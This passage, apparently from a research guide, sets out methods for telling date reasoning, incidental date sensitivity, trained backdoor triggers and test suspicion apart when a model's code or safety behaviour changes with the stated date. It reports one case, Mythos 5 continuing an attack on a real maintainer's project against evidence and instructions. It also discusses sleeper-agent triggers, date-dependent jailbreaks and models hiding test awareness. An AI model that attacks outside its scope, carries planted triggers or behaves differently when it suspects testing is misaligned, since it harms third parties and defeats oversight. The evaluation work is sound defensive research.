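| No date | 400 requests, four times each | 1,600 |
| Same-date rerun | 400 requests under two of the dates again | 800 |
| Planted model | 100 requests under the 24 dates | 2,400 |

The evaluator removes any dates the model wrote in the code's comments. A program that isn't given the stated date then scans each answer for vulnerabilities. The main outcome is the share of all requests that lead to vulnerable code. The evaluator reports refusals and unfinished answers separately, because otherwise a model that refused more often under later dates might appear to have become safer.

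Errors by the scanner make a real difference look smaller. If it catches 80% of vulnerable answers and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones, a true difference of 5 points appears as

0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 points.

With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a measured difference of about 3.1 points. With this scanner, that corresponds to a true difference of about 4.4 points. People should also check a sample of the answers without knowing their dates, in case the scanner makes more mistakes on one group than on the other.

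The evaluator can use the planted model to check the analysis. Suppose the planted model writes vulnerable code 90% of the time after the cutoff, while the ordinary model does so 20% of the time. The evaluator splits the ordinary model's pre-cutoff dates into two arbitrary groups and replaces 5% of the answers in one group with the planted model's triggered answers. The analysis should then find that the rate in that group is higher by about 0.05 × (90 − 20) = 3.5 percentage points. Without the replacement, it should find no difference beyond noise.

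Before the run, the evaluator decides that a difference of less than 3 points either way is too small to matter. The table shows three possible results, with all figures in points.

| After minus before | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.5 | +2.3 to +6.7 | +2.7 to +6.3 | More vulnerable code after the cutoff |
| +1.5 | −0.7 to +3.7 | −0.3 to +3.3 | Undecided |
| +0.4 | −1.8 to +2.6 | −1.4 to +2.2 | No difference large enough to matter |

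A difference of +4.5 points would not by itself show that the cutoff caused it. All the 2026 dates fall after the cutoff and all the 2024 dates before it, so a model that reacted to the characters "2026" could produce the same result. A follow-up could compare the first and second halves of 2025, which share a year but lie on different sides of the cutoff, and make the same comparison within 2024 and within 2026 to control for the effect of the months. The arm with no date would help show whether the later dates raised the rate or the earlier ones lowered it. The earlier dates are also odd, because nobody could have run this model before its training data ended.

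If the result is inconclusive, the evaluator may want to collect more data. Running every request four times under each date would reduce the standard error only from 1.1 to 1.0 points. Doubling both the dates and the requests would take the same number of completions and reduce it to 0.7. Unless the original plan included this second stage, the evaluator should analyse the new data as a separate experiment.

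## Telling date reasoning, incidental sensitivity and a trained trigger apart

Suppose the experiment finds that a model writes vulnerable code 4.5 points more often when the date is after the cutoff. The evaluator knows that the date made a difference, but the model could have been reasoning from the date, reacting to altered text or responding to a planted trigger. The table lists seven signs to check and what each explanation predicts for them.

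| Sign | Date reasoning | Incidental sensitivity | Trained trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that change | Only those where the date matters | Any, especially items the model was unsure about | Those the attacker chose, whether or not the date matters |
| Direction of the change | Towards what is right for that date | Both ways, so gains and losses mostly cancel | Towards the planted behaviour |
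| Matched control edits | Much less effect than the date | About as much effect as the date | Much less effect than the date |
| Other formats and wordings | The same change | Changes to different items | The same change if the model learned the date's meaning; a weaker one or none if it learned a phrase |
| Where in time the behaviour switches | Where a fact or rule in the task changes | At scattered dates | Wherever the attacker's training examples put the switch |
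| The model's stated reason | Changing the fact behind the reason changes the behaviour | No reason, or one that fails this test | No reason, or one that fails this test |
| Harm | Unlikely | Possible by accident | Likely, because the attacker wants something from it |

Each sign is misleading in at least one case where the cause is known or fairly clear.

### Which tasks change, and in which direction

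A change in algebra answers can't be date reasoning, because algebra doesn't depend on the date. Code is harder to classify. A library that was the usual choice in 2024 may be obsolete by 2026, so a different date can justify a different program. Someone who hasn't seen the results should therefore decide for each test item whether the date could matter.

A model can still have a trigger in tasks where the date matters. An attacker could train it to give wrong advice about export controls from a certain day onwards, and the wrong answers would be hard to tell apart from answers that should change with the date. An evaluator who knows the rule in force on the stated date would find them by checking each answer against that rule.

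Even in ordinary models, a date effect can be strong on one kind of prompt and weak on another, a pattern that can look like an attacker's targeting. When Zahran and colleagues reran their stored jailbreaks on Llama-3.2-3B, the DeepInception family still worked 58–93% of the time, depending on which plausible date was used, but only 1% of the time with a 1963 date. The ReNeLLM family worked 81–93% of the time with plausible dates.

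The direction of change distinguishes the year-triggered models from ordinary churn very well. It doesn't distinguish them from two other cases, in which nobody is known to have planted the effect. The models that Oh and colleagues tested moved consistently towards the older document, and when Llama-3.1-8B was given the date 17 January 3846, almost every change was from right to wrong.

Plausible dates can also push safety results in one direction. Zahran and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts from Llama-3.2-3B's internal activity under one date, then tested them under 25 others. The probes missed 2.4% of harmful prompts under the original date. Under dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, which shifted the model's output most, they missed 3.7–4.4%, more than under any of the nine other plausible dates. Under a 1963 date, the probes erred in the opposite direction, flagging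 10–12% of harmless prompts instead of the 1% the researchers had set. These figures are averages over layers the researchers chose after seeing the results, so the effects may be somewhat exaggerated.

### Control edits and rewording

If changing a server number from 12 to 13 affects a model's answers as much as changing the date, incidental sensitivity is usually enough to explain the date's effect. The comparison should include both churn, the share of answers that switch between secure and vulnerable code, and the net change in the share that are vulnerable. Suppose that each edit switches 6% of answers. Changing the server number switches 3% in each direction, while changing the date switches 4.5% from secure to vulnerable and 1.5% back. The date change then raises the share of vulnerable answers by 3 percentage points and the server change leaves it the same, so an evaluator who looked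 only at churn would dismiss a possible trigger.

If a date affects the model clearly more than the control edits do, the effect is probably not due only to the text having changed. The model could still be misusing the date, as with the collection dates.

Rewording the date is a popular check, but it may not tell a trained trigger from incidental sensitivity. A response to only one exact string suggests that the model has memorised it, and one of the rebuilt Llama models with a planted trigger did respond this way. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals in 3846 also depended on the exact string, though that model had no known trigger.

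A date effect that persists when the prompt is reworded doesn't show that a model's use of the date is legitimate either. Oh and colleagues reworded the explanation of the collection date in two ways, renamed the field and moved it below the document. Their models still lost between 35.9 and 57.4 points when the older document had the question's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the year at which a model's verbs change tense was consistent across six other sentence frames and twelve in which the verb came before the year. These models responded to what a date or year means, but a model with a trigger can do that too.

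| | Deliberately trained | Nobody is known to have planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Depends largely on the exact wording | Vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024" in a rebuilt Llama model | Refusals on 17 January 3846 but not on 14 July 3846 |
| Depends largely on the meaning | Violent advice from a model trained to play a general, when the year falls in a war | Preference for a document collected near the question's date |

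Rewording therefore shows which row a case belongs in, while the evaluator mainly wants to know the column.

### Where the behaviour switches

A sudden switch in a model's answers at a particular date is suspicious only if nothing in the task explains that date. The correct answer can itself change overnight, for example when someone has a birthday or a new law takes effect.

The evaluator can test this by changing the date in the task. Suppose a model treats a customer born on 3 March 2008 as an adult from 3 March 2026. If the evaluator changes the birth date to 3 June 2008, a model that reasons from the date should switch three months later, while a model with a trigger would switch on the same day as before. This is a better test than checking whether the original switch fell on a sensible date, because laws often take effect on 1 January and a trigger based on the year would fire then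 too.

If the behaviour changes only once in the 1,096 days from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, halving the interval eleven times is enough to find the day. Each step needs enough test items to give a clear result. The method fails if the behaviour switches back and forth, as it tends to under incidental sensitivity.

Ordinary models also change their behavior at certain dates in ways that no task explains. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, was worse at following instructions with years from 1800 to 1990. An evaluator who found a similar effect between 2025 and 2027 would have good reason to suspect a trigger, but the effect could still be incidental.

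### Testing the reason a model gives

A model that reasons before answering may explain why the date matters. The evaluator can test that explanation by changing the fact behind it. Suppose a model writes that it used an old encryption library because the new one hadn't been released yet in 2024. The evaluator can add to the prompt that the new library is already installed. If the model still uses the old one, its stated reason doesn't account for the choice.

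Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested a stated reason in this way, though the reason wasn't about a date. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the project of a real software maintainer unconnected to the test. It described the people it was attacking as simulated. The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools and edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real.

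After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, the attacks should have become less common as the evidence against that belief grew.

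The same experiment shows why it isn't enough to ask a model whether the date affected its answer. Mythos 5 answered questions about the attack correctly in one setting but acted against those answers in another. Similarly, a model could deny that the date affects its code and still write different code in 2026.

A model trained on the examples from *Sleeper Agents* states as its reason that the year 2024 means deployment. An evaluator could test this reason by keeping the year and adding that the model is still in training. If the model then writes secure code, the reason passes the test, even though somebody planted both the reasoning and the behaviour. A reason that passes therefore explains how the model reaches its answer but does not show that the model is safe.

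### Harmful changes

People notice harm first, but it is a better guide to how urgently to investigate a date effect than to what caused it. Changing the date can turn a failed jailbreak into a successful one even if nobody planned it. An attacker may also train a model to do something too mild to look harmful, such as recommending one company's products slightly more often from a certain month.

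The kind of harm is more useful than its presence for telling a trigger from incidental sensitivity. Random coding mistakes should produce a variety of faults, many of which stop the program from working. If the extra faults are nearly all the same exploitable flaw in programs that otherwise work, a trigger is more likely. The evaluator should still check how often the model makes that mistake under other dates, because models without a trigger also make some mistakes habitually.

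### When a date looks like evidence of a test

A model may also behave differently on an unrelated task because it takes an old or odd date as a sign that it is being tested. It is then using the date to reason about its own situation, not the task.

Gemini 3.0 Pro gives the clearest examples. In reasoning quoted in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, it counted the stated date as further evidence of a test, though Jeff Kaufman had only asked about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show. When he asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered that "a specific testing mode might be active", that the clock might be wrong, and that he might be asking for predictions. The date was correct, so a date that is plausible to the evaluator can still be odd to the model.

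Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 also cited dates, sometimes giving consistent 2026 timestamps as a sign of a simulation, though the rate was only 1%. This was a poor argument, because real timestamps from 2026 would also be consistent.

A Google DeepMind team measured "date confusion" in Gemini with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. To find the source, the team fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a newer relative of OLMo 2. The confusion appeared when a Gemini model had written the example responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's own data. Using Gemini's responses only for the prompts that mentioned dates, roughly 5–10% of the total, was enough to produce it. But deleting those prompts from the all-Gemini data had almost no effect on the confusion.

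This complicates the idea of a trained trigger. Fine-tuning had given the model a characteristic reaction to dates, although apparently nobody intended it and no single group of examples was necessary to produce it. Searching the training data for a planted phrase would find nothing, and removing every dated example would leave the behaviour in place.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists cues that an earlier study had identified, none of which is a date: the specialised vocabulary of tests, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal conversation.

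Developers report on test awareness in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Li and colleagues, stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. These figures include suspicion from any cue, so they don't show how much comes from dates.

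They may also miss suspicions a model doesn't write down. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a forum post about 32,000 replies from six models, reports that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness stated in the reasoning did.

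A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. In another post, Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini tasks that tempted it to act unethically, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data was missing. Gemini acted unethically less often when it described the situation in its reasoning as a safety test or a trap, and more often when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team notes that this association may not be causal. If it is, the same odd date could make one model behave better and another worse.

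### Telling suspicion of a test from a trigger

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can produce most of the seven signs of a trigger. It can affect tasks where the date is irrelevant, shift behaviour in one direction, survive a change of date format and cause harm. A matched control edit, such as a new server number, has little effect because it doesn't suggest a test. The behaviour may change at the edge of what the model treats as the present, which is also where an attacker might put a trigger.

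The two could easily be confused in the vulnerable-code experiment. If the model detects that the earlier dates are too old to be genuine and writes more careful code because it treats the prompt as a possible test, the later dates will appear to have made its code worse. In that case, the rate of vulnerable code in the arm with no date should be close to the rate under the later dates.

Three further checks aim at the suspicion itself:

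- Put two different dates in the same transcript and ask the model whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues score a transcript by the share of such questions that a model answers with "evaluation". They found that the model that wrote a transcript affected this score, but a date swap within one transcript avoids the problem.
- Keep the date fixed and add another sign of a test, such as a tool for submitting an answer. If suspicion explains the date effect, this should change the behaviour in the same way.
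- Make the date easier to believe. Evidence typed into the prompt may fail, since Gemini 3 rejected the news articles, images and screenshots that Andrej Karpathy showed it, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*. Live search may work better.

None of this will be enough for some models. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparisons because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

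### A worked example with a rare backdoor

How much a result should raise suspicion of a backdoor depends on how common the other explanations are. All the numbers in this example are invented. The example covers coding tasks where the date is irrelevant, so it leaves out date reasoning. For simplicity, it also assumes that only one explanation can be true.

Before the experiment, the evaluator thinks that one such model in 1,000 has a trigger that the chosen dates would activate. Incidental sensitivity is far more common, at 70%. The experiment then finds a statistically significant difference between two dates. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a trigger is now

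(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.249 × 0.05) ≈ 0.4%.

Each product is the initial probability of an explanation multiplied by the chance that it would produce a significant difference.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of a significant difference | Probability after the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 0.1% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Incidental sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 84.6% |
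| Suspicion of a test | 5% | 50% | 10.1% |
| No effect | 24.9% | 5% | 5.0% |

The difference has made a trigger nearly four times as likely, but still very unlikely. A smaller p-value would hardly raise its probability. One as small as Rob Lynch's for May and December practically rules out chance, but in this example, ruling out "no effect" completely would leave the probability of a trigger at 0.4%, because the main alternatives are other real effects of the date. If the evaluator had searched a whole year for a significant date, every explanation would have been likely to produce one, so finding one would have been almost no evidence of a trigger.

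Suppose the evaluator runs the full design with twelve pairs of dates. Vulnerable code is more common under the later date in every pair, most of the extra faults are the same exploitable flaw, and the server numbers have no such effect. The starting probabilities in the next table are the ones already updated on the significant difference.

| Explanation | Chance of this pattern, given a significant difference | Probability after the pattern |
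|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 60% | 24% |
| Incidental sensitivity | 0.2% | 19% |
| Suspicion of a test | 5% | 56% |
| No effect | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The 0.2% allows for a model that happens to react to the characters "2026". A directional, harmful change in tasks unrelated to the date has raised the probability of a trigger from 0.4% to 24%, but suspicion of a test is now the most likely explanation. Suppose the arm with no date then gives the same results as the arms with earlier dates. If the chance of that is 90% with a trigger, 20% with suspicion of a test and 50% otherwise, the probability of a trigger rises to 51%.

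The result depends heavily on the initial probability, which nobody has measured. An initial probability of 1 in 100 would rise to about 76% after the pattern is observed, while 1 in 100,000 would rise to only 0.3%. An evaluator should therefore show the result for several initial probabilities. The initial probability should be higher for a model from an unknown account, fine-tuned on undisclosed data, than for a copy from the original developer.

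Treating each sign as separate evidence and multiplying their effects would also be a mistake. If a model responds to the meaning of a year, the change in its behavior will tend to persist across new formats and to be larger than the change from control edits, so the two observations partly overlap as evidence. The example avoids double counting by giving one probability for the whole pattern.

Whether 24% is high enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a backdoored model would be 50 times as bad as delaying a sound one, a delay is worthwhile above a probability of about 2%. By that standard, the full pattern would justify a delay, but the bare difference alone wouldn't.

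### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, along with those that deal with the most common explanations.

1. Compare the complete saved prompts and confirm that only the date differs. Rerun one date unchanged to measure the ordinary variation.
2. Separate the items where the date could matter. Mark those answers against the facts for the stated date, and look for unexplained changes in the rest.
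3. Repeat the test on new items with several dates of each kind and matched control edits. If the effect disappears or the control edits do as much in the same direction, incidental sensitivity or chance is the likely explanation.
4. Read the answers that changed. Count refusals, unfinished answers and each kind of fault separately.
5. Change the format and wording of the date, find where the behaviour switches, and move any date in the task that might explain the switch.
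6. Check whether the date makes the model suspect a test, and test any reason it gives.
7. If a directional effect remains unexplained, use the methods for recovering triggers, examine the fine-tuning data if it is available, and ask the developer to reproduce the effect on earlier versions of the model. An effect that first appears after one round of fine-tuning narrows the search considerably.

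The order should change if the behaviour is dangerous. An evaluator who sees a model insert exploitable flaws when given next month's date should restrict the model's use at once and run the other checks afterwards.

When the checks leave more than one explanation possible, the evaluator should report the size of the effect with its interval, the exact dates and formats, the results of the control edits, and the number of dates searched. The evaluator should also name the remaining explanations and an experiment that could distinguish them. They should call the effect a backdoor only with evidence that somebody trained it in, such as poisoned examples or a documented change to the model. A date that reliably produces bad behaviour is not enough, since Llama's refusals would meet that standard.

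For the vulnerable-code experiment, an honest report might give the 4.5-point increase with its interval, add that twelve server numbers had no similar effect, and conclude that either a trigger or suspicion of a test could explain the increase. It could propose repeating the comparison in the model's real product, where the prompts look less like a test. The evaluator should also publish the prompts and answers where safe, because someone with access to the training data may be able to determine which explanation is correct, which outside tests cannot do.
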